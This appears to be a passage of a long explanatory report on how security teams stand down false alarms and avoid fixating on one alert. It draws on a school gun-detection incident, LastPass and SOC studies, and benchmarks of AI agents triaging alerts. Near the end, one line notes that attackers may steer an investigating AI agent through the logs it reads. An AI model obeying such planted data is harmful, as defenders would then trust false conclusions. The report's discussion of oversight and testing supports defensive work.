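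*Students sue Baltimore County schools* (Griffith, 2026) quotes the complaint's charge that officials used the technology with "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts". This is hard to accept literally, because officials followed a protocol when they canceled the alert. The Inspector General's findings much better support the narrower claim that the procedures were inadequate.

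The most serious factual dispute is whether the principal had seen the cancellation when she called the officer. Lon Engel, a lawyer for the students, says that she "overrides" the cancellation, which implies that she had. The Inspector General reports her account that she hadn't. IBTimes UK describes the complaint more cautiously, saying that she didn't acknowledge the cancellation. Her letter to parents mentions the cancellation before her call, but she wrote it the next day, when she knew about both. Phone records showing when she opened each message might settle the question.

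### How the alert outlived its cancellation

The cancellation closed the alert inside Omnilert and sent a notice to the people who had received it, but it could not change a screenshot of the alert. According to the lawsuit, as described in WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response*, the principal sent the resource officer a screenshot of Allen holding the bag, and the officer then notified the county police.

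The description also became more alarming as it was passed on. Omnilert had reported an object that might be a gun, and three officials had decided it wasn't one, but the first officer to arrive was responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. If the remark in the lawsuit is accurate, at least one officer knew the report came from Omnilert, but Simpson says the responding officers had not seen the cancellation.

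Officers who had known about the cancellation would have had good reason to approach differently. Suppose 1% of the alerts that reach the district show a real gun, and its reviewers wrongly cancel 5% of those and correctly cancel 99% of the rest. After a cancellation, the chance of a real gun falls from 1% to about 0.05%, or one in 2,000. The screenshot shouldn't have raised that chance again, because it came from the footage the reviewers had just judged harmless.

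Engel asks why ten other officers who had identified the object as chips didn't tell the ones on their way to the school. He may be assuming too much, since ten people in the police department received the alert but the official timeline names only one who reviewed it. The others may not have known that the precinct was sending anyone to Kenwood.

The principal's mistake looks partly like attentional tunneling. If her account is right, she was studying the enlarged image while the message she needed was elsewhere on her phone. But she was still looking for more information when she tried to contact safety staff, which counts against the idea that she had settled on one explanation.

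Communication failed after her call. A precinct that hears of a weapon at a school and doesn't know about a cancellation has good reason to send officers, so this can go wrong even if nobody there is fixated on one signal.

More careful reading by one principal would have prevented this incident, but it isn't a reliable safeguard. If each of 15 recipients independently has a 95% chance of noticing a cancellation within ten minutes, the chance that at least one misses it is 54%. With five recipients, it is 23%. Most people who miss a cancellation will do nothing, but a single phone call can start an armed response. This supports the recommendation to reconsider how many people receive alerts, although with a shorter list, fewer people get an early warning of a real gun.

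### Canceling an alert without correcting it

Hawaii made a different mistake in January 2018, when its emergency agency sent a false ballistic missile warning to phones across the state. Civil Beat (2018) reports that officials canceled the alert at 8:12 a.m., about five minutes after sending it. Canceling it stopped further broadcasts and text messages but sent no correction to people who had already received the warning.

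At 8:26, state officials called the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), and nobody answered. They got through at 8:30, and a FEMA official helped them issue a correction. It went out at 8:45, 33 minutes after the cancellation. Until then, people in Hawaii had no such message, whereas at Kenwood a correction was sent but a recipient missed it.

Federal requirements for alert software were part of the problem. According to ExecutiveGov's *DHS OIG Report Underscores FEMA's Oversight on Alert & Warning System*, an inspector general found that FEMA did not adequately require vendors to include functions such as previewing or canceling an alert. It also didn't require vendors to train the officials who would use the software. A cancel button is useful, but a team also needs a prewritten correction it can send without help.

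### What a stand-down needs

Each of these failures suggests a condition that a team should meet before it treats a response as over. The examples are invented.

| Condition | Gun alert at a school | Suspected break-in on a laptop |
|---|---|---|
| A named person decides | The safety manager on duty closes the alert; a police supervisor recalls the officers | The incident lead decides, or a named deputy |
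| That person gives a reason | "It's a chip bag. Two cameras show it clearly." | "The user was traveling. We phoned her and she confirmed the login." |
| Every recipient confirms | Staff phone anyone who hasn't replied within two minutes | Analysts, the help desk and the outside provider reply in the ticket |
| Someone can recall the response | The dispatcher radios the cars | The lead has a list of every block and isolation to lift |
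| Everyone knows what would reopen the case | A clearer image, a witness or a shot | Another odd login, or a second machine with the same signs |

The school example needs two decision-makers because a school official can close an alert but can't give orders to the police. The two decision-makers should agree in advance how to reach each other, including after hours. Kenwood's alert came in the evening, so the resource officer called the precinct.

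Giving a reason for a cancellation lets other people check the decision. Someone who sees only "canceled" beside an image that seems to show a gun may suspect a mistake, while "chip bag" gives them something to look for in the picture. Putting the cancellation on the image itself also helps. If Omnilert's link had opened a picture with "CANCELED 7:06" across it, the principal would have seen the notice while zooming in, and any screenshot sent to the police would have included it.

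Confirming that everyone has received a stand-down takes time, so the team should send it immediately and then follow up with the people who haven't replied.

When someone reports a weapon at a school, the dispatcher could check whether the school has canceled an alert in the past hour, because the caller may have missed the cancellation. The police should still send officers, since the caller may have seen a different person or a real gun. But the dispatcher can tell the officers about the canceled alert while they are on the way and phone the school's safety office. At Kenwood, the first officer arrived six minutes after the principal's report, so there was probably enough time for a call.

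Reviewers will sometimes cancel an alert about a real gun, so Omnilert's statement that "a canceled alert must stay canceled" is too strict as a general rule. New evidence should reopen the case at once. Someone who merely disagrees about the same image should call the person who canceled the alert. If nobody answers, they may still call the police, but they should say that reviewers dismissed the alert.

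### When is an intrusion over?

A reviewer can settle a gun alert in two minutes by looking at the image again, but it is much harder for a team to declare a computer network break-in over. The intruder may be hiding, so the team has to judge how strongly a lack of new signs suggests that the intruder is gone.

Under the guide by Nelson and colleagues at NIST, an organization declares the end of recovery according to criteria it chooses, after checking the restored systems and confirming that they work normally. CISA's rule of going back to the analysis when new signs appear still applies after an agency thinks it has removed the intruder. Neither document specifies how many quiet days are enough.

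A team can estimate that number. Suppose that after the cleanup there is a 20% chance that the intruder still has a way in, and that the team's monitoring would have a 5% chance each day of revealing them. Every quiet day then multiplies the odds that they are still there by 0.95:

| Quiet days | Chance that the intruder is still there |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 14 | 11% |
| 30 | 5% |
| 60 | 1% |

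Now suppose the extra monitoring costs $2,000 a day and finding the intruder would prevent $1 million in damage. A day of monitoring is worth its cost as long as the chance that the intruder is still there is above 4% (0.04 × 0.05 × $1 million = $2,000). The team should therefore keep up the monitoring for about 35 days. If the monitoring can't detect the intruder, the chance stays at 20% however long the team waits.

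LastPass, which makes a password manager, announced the end of an investigation too early. In August 2022, an intruder stole source code and technical information from the company. On September 15, LastPass said it had completed its investigation with the security firm Mandiant and had found no sign of the intruder beyond a four-day period in August. LastPass later said the intruder had used the stolen information to begin a second attack, which lasted from August 12 until late October. The second attack gave the intruder copies of customers' password vaults.

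LastPass later explained that the intruder used different methods in the second attack, so the connection wasn't obvious at first. The September statement may have been accurate about the evidence the investigators had. But after being removed from one system, the intruder still knew what they had learned there. Before closing a case like this, a team should ask what someone could do next with the stolen information, and monitor the systems they could target.

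In physical security, giving the all-clear too early can lead to deaths. At Virginia Tech in April 2007, a gunman killed two students in a dormitory at about 7:15 a.m. The police suspected one victim's boyfriend and believed he had left campus, and the university didn't lock down the campus. Nearly two and a half hours later, the gunman killed 30 more people in another building. A state review panel found that the police might have concluded too early that their first lead was a good one, or at least given university officials that impression.

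The police had a sensible lead, but they hadn't found the boyfriend, so the university was relying on an unconfirmed explanation. A more cautious message would have said that the police had a suspect and that the gunman might still be on campus.

### Closing one alert and ending the watch

Proving an alert false does not show that nothing else is wrong. If the man on the fence at the freight depot had been a lost hiker, the guards would have been right to close the alert about him, but the truck would still have been gone.

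They need to check the whole period from the first alert until everyone is back at their post. At Kenwood, the safety staff had finished with the alert by 7:06, but officers were still busy at the school after 7:23. The published accounts don't suggest that a real threat was developing elsewhere, but if one had been, the gap in police coverage would have come well after the cancellation.

Before ending the response, someone who didn't work on the original alert should list what else happened during that period:

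- Which other alerts arrived, and did anyone open them?
- Which cameras, doors or log sources stopped working?
- Which posts did people leave, and who covered them?
- What did anyone dismiss because it seemed to be part of the first event?

The last item would have prompted the third guard to recheck the dark camera, which needed a new explanation once the climber proved harmless. In a security operations center, an analyst who clears a suspicious laptop should likewise recheck any alert that a colleague closed as "same laptop".

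This check might take a guard or an analyst ten minutes. It is worth doing even when the first alert seems to have been accidental, because an attacker can stage a false alarm as easily as a real disturbance. If two more alerts from the same period are still unexplained, the team should close the first alert and continue the watch.

The people caught up in the response also need to hear that it is over and why. Allen told WMAR-2 News that the principal didn't speak to him until three days after the police handcuffed him. He said he now sometimes stays inside after practice until his ride arrives.

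## What helps a team keep the wider picture in view?

Reviewing what else happened during a response can reveal a second threat, but by then it may be too late to stop it. Several remedies aim to catch the threat sooner. The best direct evidence, from one small trial, supports a fixed list of checks that makes analysts look at neighboring alerts. Most of the other remedies come from aviation, medicine and airport screening, and their results are mixed. None of the trials described here tested a remedy against a decoy.

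### A fixed list of checks

Kersten, Mulders and colleagues (2023), in *‘Give Me Structure’*, worked with three senior analysts to write down how to investigate a network alert. Their list has 13 checks in four stages:

- Relevance: how specific and how old is the rule behind the alert, and does the SOC monitor this part of the network?
- Additional alerts: how often has this alert appeared before, and what else appeared on the same machines around that time?
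- Context: what do the logs show about the traffic and about the target's behavior afterward?
- Attack evidence: what attack would this be, who is behind it, and did it succeed?

The second stage deals most directly with fixation because it makes the analyst look at evidence besides the first alert, and that evidence may contradict their first explanation.

Ten junior analysts at a commercial SOC, all student interns, each judged 80 alerts from a pool of 200. Five used the list and five worked as usual. The pool included 22 alerts from attacks the researchers had staged. A more senior analyst had labeled 50 alerts, including those 22, so the researchers could score the answers.

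| Correct judgments | With the list | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts that needed escalation | 39 of 44 (89%) | 29 of 44 (66%) |
| Alerts that didn't | 53 of 56 (95%) | 53 of 56 (95%) |
| All labeled alerts | 92% | 82% |

The list helped with one alert of a type that was usually false at this SOC. Two analysts without the list dismissed it. Analysts with the list found another alert involving the same address and escalated both. One of them called this weird, because alerts of that type were "never interesting for us".

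The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. The researchers had the first five hires use the list and the next five work without it, rather than assigning analysts at random. The first group also had extra training. Two of the five analysts without the list did about as well as those with it, so the other three account for most of the gap. If we divided the ten analysts' scores into two groups at random, a gap this large would appear about 8% of the time.

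Kersten and colleagues also didn't measure how long the checks took. If the checks added three minutes to each of 100 alerts a day, the team would need five more hours of work a day. The extra time may still be worthwhile, since the list improved the analysts' judgment mainly on the alerts that mattered.

### Linking five alerts on three machines

Looking up neighboring alerts by hand works for one alert at a time. Correlation of alerts applies the same idea to the whole queue. Suppose these five alerts arrive in one morning:

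| Alert | Time | Machine | What happened | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9:02 | Reception laptop | A document started a script | Mia |
| 2 | 9:20 | File server | First login ever from the reception laptop | Mia |
| 3 | 9:31 | File server | A program read stored passwords | Mia |
| 4 | 9:50 | Backup server | Administrator login from the file server | Backup admin |
| 5 | 9:52 | Reception laptop | Cryptocurrency mining software, score 96% | Mia |

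The software could link them in five steps:

1. It puts the alerts in one format. If one product records the laptop's name and another its network address, the software looks up which machine had that address at the time.
2. It lists every machine and account in each alert, including the machine a login came from.
3. It links any two alerts that share a machine or an account and are less than an hour apart.
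4. It puts all alerts that connect, directly or through others, into one group.
5. It sorts the group by time, so that an analyst can ask what course of events would produce it.

Alert 4 has no machine or account in common with alert 1, but alerts 2 and 3 connect them through the file server, so all five end up in one group. Read in order, they suggest that someone ran a script on the receptionist's laptop, used her account to reach the file server, found a password there and used it to enter the backup server. Ransomware gangs often attack backups first so that the victim can't restore its files.

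*ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) describes an investigation as a walk along links between alerts. The analyst starts at one alert, picks a machine or account it mentions, and moves on to other alerts that mention the same one.

### When the grouping is wrong

If the software links only alerts that are less than 15 minutes apart, alerts 2 and 3 stay together and the team gets four separate tickets. The analyst who receives alert 4 then sees only an administrator logging in to a backup server, which happens every day.

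No single time limit suits every attack. The eight attacks that Wu and colleagues staged on a test network lasted from 11 minutes to more than five days. One ransomware attack raised 2,770 alerts in 47 minutes.

Linking alerts too freely also hides the pattern. Nearly every machine contacts the login server, so counting that server as a link would group hundreds of unrelated alerts with the five. The software could ignore any machine that appears in a large share of alerts, but it might then miss an attack on the login server.

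Even when the alerts are grouped correctly, the group can make a decoy look central. The mining alert has the highest score, so a product might well name the group "Mining software on reception laptop". An analyst who trusts that title cleans the laptop and closes all five alerts, including the one from the backup server. Ranking the alerts by their number of links doesn't help, because alerts 2 and 3 have four links, alerts 1 and 5 have three, and alert 4 has two. An intruder could also make the mining software restart 40 times, which would put the decoy at the center of the group.

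A team can guard against fixating on one signal by requiring a reason for closing each alert in a group. "Mining software" explains alert 5 and perhaps alert 1, but not the login to the backup server.

Ndichu and colleagues found 30 studies of correlation and related methods, but the main ones almost all used public test data. They are good evidence that software can piece together recorded attacks, but they don't show how much this helps analysts in a working SOC.

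### Judging before seeing the AI's verdict

An analyst can record a judgment before opening the AI's verdict. This prevents the AI from supplying the first explanation, as it may have done in Microsoft's email trial.

Fogliato and colleagues (2022) tested the method with 19 veterinary radiologists in *Who Goes First?*. Those who gave a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterward, whether the AI was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. The method may therefore lead people to anchor on their own first answer instead of the AI's.

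In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues tested several ways of making people think before relying on an AI, such as having them give their own answer first. In this online study of 199 people, participants using these methods accepted fewer wrong recommendations than those who saw the AI's advice with an explanation, but they liked the methods less.

The radiologists took no longer when they answered first, but a full investigation by hand adds time. Banstola and colleagues investigated four tickets by hand and then again with their AI assistant, and the two rounds together took about 23 minutes per ticket. On four other tickets they used the assistant first, and that round took about ten minutes. A team could investigate by hand first only for a random sample of alerts and for those that might lead to a disruptive action, such as shutting down a server.

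### A second reader

If two analysts each miss 20% of real threats and work independently, and the team escalates whatever either of them flags, the pair misses 4%. But if the second analyst sees the first one's verdicts and goes along with 60% of the missed threats, the pair misses 12%.

A second analyst also adds false alarms and doubles the reading time. If two analysts each wrongly flag 10% of harmless alerts, and their errors are independent, together they will flag 19%.

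Medicine offers good evidence that a second reader helps. In *Computer Aids and Human Second Reading as Interventions in Screening Mammography*, Taylor and Potts (2008) pooled studies of breast screening and found that having two people read each mammogram detected more cancers. If the program also had a way to settle disagreements between readers, fewer women had to return for further tests.

Working in pairs may help much less. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues compared individuals and pairs in a simulated cockpit with an automated aid. Pairs were just as likely as individuals to miss events that the aid failed to report and to follow its wrong instructions.

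A second reader who sees only the same ticket can correct a misjudged alert but won't find an attack on another machine. To help with the wider picture, the second reader needs access to the neighboring alerts.

### Keeping one person off the alert

On December 29, 1972, the crew of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 was dealing with a landing gear light near Miami. Nobody in the cockpit noticed in time that the plane was descending, and 101 people died. Airlines now have one pilot fly while the other monitors, and train crews to keep someone flying the plane when something goes wrong.

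A security team can do much the same by having one person keep an overview while the others work on the alert. That person watches for failed cameras, unstaffed posts and new alerts elsewhere. Nobody at the depot was free to do this.

A study of hospital teams provides some support for keeping the leader out of hands-on work. Cooper and Wakelam (1999), in *Leadership of Resuscitation Teams*, observed 20 attempts to revive patients. When the leader took part in the hands-on work, the team was less structured and performed its tasks less effectively. But leaders may have stepped in because the team was already struggling, so the study can't show that staying back improved performance.

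Keeping one person on the overview leaves a team of three with only two people for the response. Someone with no assigned task is also the first person others will ask for help. The overview therefore has to be an assigned job, and the person who has it should hand it to someone else before joining the response.

### Planted threats

Airport scanners can insert a picture of a gun or a knife into the X-ray image of a real bag. The machine then shows the screener that the picture was a test and whether they caught it. This gives screeners practice and feedback, and lets managers measure how many threats each screener finds.

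The method could also make threats less rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers search simulated luggage for targets. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the bags contained one, but 30% when only one bag in 100 did. In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped volunteers keep finding targets when they became rare again.

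A SOC that receives 10,000 alerts a day would need to plant about 500 threats a day for threats to make up 5% of its alerts, which is hardly practical. If filtering leaves its analysts only 100 alerts a day to read, five planted threats would be enough, and reading them would take about 5% of the team's time.

Even a few planted alerts can give a rough measure of performance. If analysts find eight out of ten, their true detection rate could be from 44% to 97%, so a manager should collect results for months before judging anyone. Kersten and colleagues staged their attacks by replaying recorded malicious traffic in a copy of the SOC's systems, which suggests that such tests are technically manageable.

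To test for fixation, a supervisor could plant a dramatic alert on one machine and subtle signs of a break-in on two others. The supervisor must keep a list of the tests and be able to stop any response to them. A planted gun alert should never be able to reach the police, and analysts must not be allowed to close a real alert because they assume it is a test.

### Comparing rival explanations

Richards Heuer, a CIA analyst, developed a method called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses. The analyst lists several explanations, checks each piece of evidence against all of them, and favors the explanation that the evidence contradicts least. In the five-alert example, the mining software fits both a simple mining infection and a wider break-in, so finding it doesn't help the analyst choose between them. Mining alone doesn't easily explain the login to the backup server.

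Analysis of competing hypotheses is meant to reduce confirmation bias, but it has worked less well in tests than expected. Lehner and colleagues (2008) found in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analysis* that it reduced the bias only among people without professional experience in analysis. For *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the method or not. Those trained in it skipped some of its steps. The evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have made their judgments less consistent.

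Filling in a full table for every alert would also take far too long. An analyst could instead write down two explanations and one check that would tell them apart. For the five alerts, the check could be to phone the backup administrator and ask whether they had just logged in. This shorter version takes a minute or two, but the experiments didn't test it.

*Not Until the Evidence Says So* (2026) applies a similar idea to AI. A language model investigates accidents such as engine failures, keeps a list of rival explanations, and names the next check that would tell them apart. The researchers also remove evidence from some cases to see whether the model then closes them less often, as it should. A SOC could test its analysts or AI tools the same way.

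### AI agents that search the logs

An AI agent doesn't get tired of searching logs, so it could look for the wider pattern while people deal with the first alert. How well it does in tests seems to depend a lot on how much help it gets.

| Test | What the agent starts with | Task | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | One alert, related details and 57 tables of logs | Find a detail from another alert in the same attack | 0.606 out of 1 (Claude Opus 4.5) |
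| Chona, Kozlov and Kumar (2026), in *Cyber Defense Benchmark* | 75,000 to 135,000 log records and no hints | Find the time of every malicious event | 3.8% of malicious events (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* | One alert and four days of searchable logs | Escalate or dismiss the alert | 60% of attack alerts caught with a common design, 97% with a new one (both GPT-4.1) |

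Wu's test has 589 questions and gives partial credit: 0.4 for reaching the last step before the answer, and less for earlier steps. The best agent therefore answered at most about 61% of the questions correctly. GPT-4o, an older model, scored 0.293. Every answer connects to the first alert, so there is always something for the agent to find.

The agents in the *Cyber Defense Benchmark* had no such starting point. To pass, a model had to find at least half the malicious events for every type of attacker activity, and the best model did so for five of 13 types. MSSP Alert's *New Simbian Benchmark Shows Cyber Defense Limits of AI Models* reports an average success of 46% for the same model. This figure appears to measure something different, so it shouldn't replace the 3.8%. The benchmark comes from Simbian, which sells security agents and benefits if plain models do badly.

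At the other extreme, the survey *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) describes Clouseau, an agent that starts from one suspicious item and reconstructs the rest of the attack. Across 21 scenarios, it averaged 99.78% on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed items and false alarms. The gap between 3.8% and 99.78% can't come from the models alone, because the tasks, data, scoring and amount of help also differ.

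Even the wording of a question can help. For *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) collected 25 incidents from training sites for security analysts. Many of the original questions gave away part of the answer, for example by asking which address had carried out the port scan, so the researchers asked instead whether there was any evidence of a scan. Newer models did much better than older ones, especially on complex tasks.

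*Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, 2026) tested five models on more than 50 scenarios and found that their types of mistakes varied with log format and prompt wording. *Benchmarking LLM-Assisted Blue Teaming via Standardized Threat Hunting* (2025) found that models did better with a standard sequence of steps than with open-ended reasoning, which fits the results for junior analysts.

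AI companies have released stronger models since these tests, so the scores probably understate what the newest agents can do. For now, a SOC could reasonably use an agent to find leads, but it shouldn't treat an agent's failure to find anything as evidence that the network is safe.

### Do AI agents anchor on the first alert?

*ProvAgent* (2026) splits an investigation among four AI agents, partly because a single agent's early mistakes can bias its later steps. This reasoning supports the design but doesn't test for anchoring. To test for it directly, researchers could start the same agent from different alerts in one attack and check whether it reaches the same conclusion each time.

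*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* provides the closest evidence, because it recorded every search the agents made. It tested five common agent designs on 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from attacks. Every design missed at least 40% of the attack alerts. When none of an agent's searches returned any records, four of the five designs dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts, even though an empty result may only mean that the agent searched in the wrong place. This looks more like the "everything is fine" error than like fixation on a dramatic alert.

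Asking an agent to review its own work made its decisions less accurate. One design corrected 16 wrong decisions but reversed 79 correct ones, and another corrected 25 but reversed 132.

The five designs often missed different attacks. Together, they escalated 88% of the attack alerts, compared with 60% for the best single design. But a team that escalated everything any of them flagged would also have to look at 143 of the 1,022 harmless alerts.

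The researchers then built a new system in which one agent investigates and commits to a verdict, a second challenges the verdict without seeing the first one's reasoning, and a third decides. The system can dismiss an alert only if it finds positive evidence that the activity is harmless or has searched thoroughly enough. It missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. Each alert took about 13 seconds to process and cost about 11 cents.

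This doesn't show that a devil's advocate prevents missed attacks. All 31 verdicts that the deciding agent overturned were false alarms. On a smaller set of 300 alerts, the first agent working alone caught the same share of attacks as the full system. The better detection therefore probably came from the first agent's new instructions and stricter rules for evidence, while the later stages mainly removed false alarms.

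The 3.1% figure is also weak evidence about quieter attacks, because all but five of the 225 attack alerts came from two noisy kinds of website scanning. The system missed four of the other five. In a second scenario, it missed one of 20. In that case, the agent searched for a web address that appeared in only one record and found only the alert it had started from. All three agents agreed on a verdict. This is the clearest sign of anchoring in these tests, but it is a single case.

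When a search finds nothing, the analyst or agent should record the result and its scope, such as "no other logins by this account since Monday", and leave the alert open if the result doesn't rule out an attack. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026) likewise favors more "uncertain" verdicts if that means fewer wrong ones.

Attackers may be able to influence an agent through the data it reads, so a team should be able to check the agent's conclusions against the original logs.

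### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Article 26 requires organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

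The article is stricter about systems that identify people from a distance, such as face recognition on security cameras. An organization can't act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law can exempt police, border and asylum authorities where the rule would be disproportionate.

Many of the systems described in earlier sections fall outside Article 14:

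- AI triage in a SOC is mostly outside. The law covers safety components of critical infrastructure, but its introduction excludes components used solely for cybersecurity.
- Software that detects guns on camera isn't on the list of high-risk uses as such. It could still fall under the law if it also identified people, for example.
- Airport screening equipment comes under separate aviation rules. EU officials must take the AI Act's requirements into account when they write new ones.
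- Air defense is outside when the system serves only military, defense or national security purposes.

A tool that watches employees for signs of insider theft might be covered, because the list includes some systems that monitor workers' behavior.

The requirements don't apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026.

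### Does awareness change what people do?

Awareness of automation bias seems to help with only part of the problem. In the cockpit experiment by Skitka and colleagues, training about the bias made people less likely to follow an automated aid's wrong instructions. It didn't make them better at noticing events the aid failed to report, which is what a security team has to do when the AI misses an attack.

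General security training has an even weaker record. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Ho, Mirian and colleagues sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees of a healthcare organization over eight months. Recent annual training made no significant difference to whether employees fell for them. Training shown to employees after they clicked a fake link only slightly reduced later failures. Security specialists might learn more from training than these general employees did.

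Experiencing the AI's mistakes may work better than being warned about them. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, let some participants experience the aid's failures during training and only told others that it could fail. The first group checked its advice more carefully afterward, though still not completely. Planting mistakes in the AI's output could give a security team similar experience.

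Article 14's wording about awareness is therefore a weak safeguard by itself. The rule that two people must separately verify a face recognition match is more promising because it changes the procedure and doesn't rely on them remembering automation bias. But if both see the AI's match before comparing the faces, they may still make the same mistake.

### A protocol for one shift

This protocol is for a SOC, but guards could follow most of it with cameras and doors in place of machines and accounts. "Borrowed" means the support comes from another field.

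| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| At the start of the shift, name one person to keep the overview and one to take over from them | Borrowed from aviation and resuscitation |
| Before closing an alert, check what else happened on the same machines and accounts | Tested in a SOC, in one small trial without random assignment |
| When a search finds nothing, write down what it covered, and don't treat the result alone as a reason to close the alert | Tested on AI agents as part of a larger design, untested on people |
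| Before a disruptive action, record a judgment before opening the AI's verdict | Borrowed from medicine |
| For a serious alert, write down two explanations and one check that would separate them | Untested in this short form; the longer method has mixed results |
| Give a separate reason for closing each alert in a group | Untested |
| While others work on a serious alert, have the overview person list every new alert and failed sensor elsewhere | Untested |
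| Have a second analyst reread ten randomly chosen closed alerts without seeing the earlier verdicts | Borrowed from breast screening |
| Plant two test alerts, at least one of them quiet, and tell the analysts afterward how they did | Borrowed from airport screening |

The full protocol takes a lot of analysts' time. Four analysts on an eight-hour shift have 32 hours in total. The overview takes eight hours, three extra minutes on each of 100 alerts take five, and ten rereadings and two test alerts, at ten minutes each, take two. Together these steps take about 15 hours, nearly half the team's time, and the protocol has other steps as well.

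A smaller team could start with the neighboring alerts and assign someone to the overview role only while a serious alert is open. It would then need a rule that the second person to join a response first asks who has that role.
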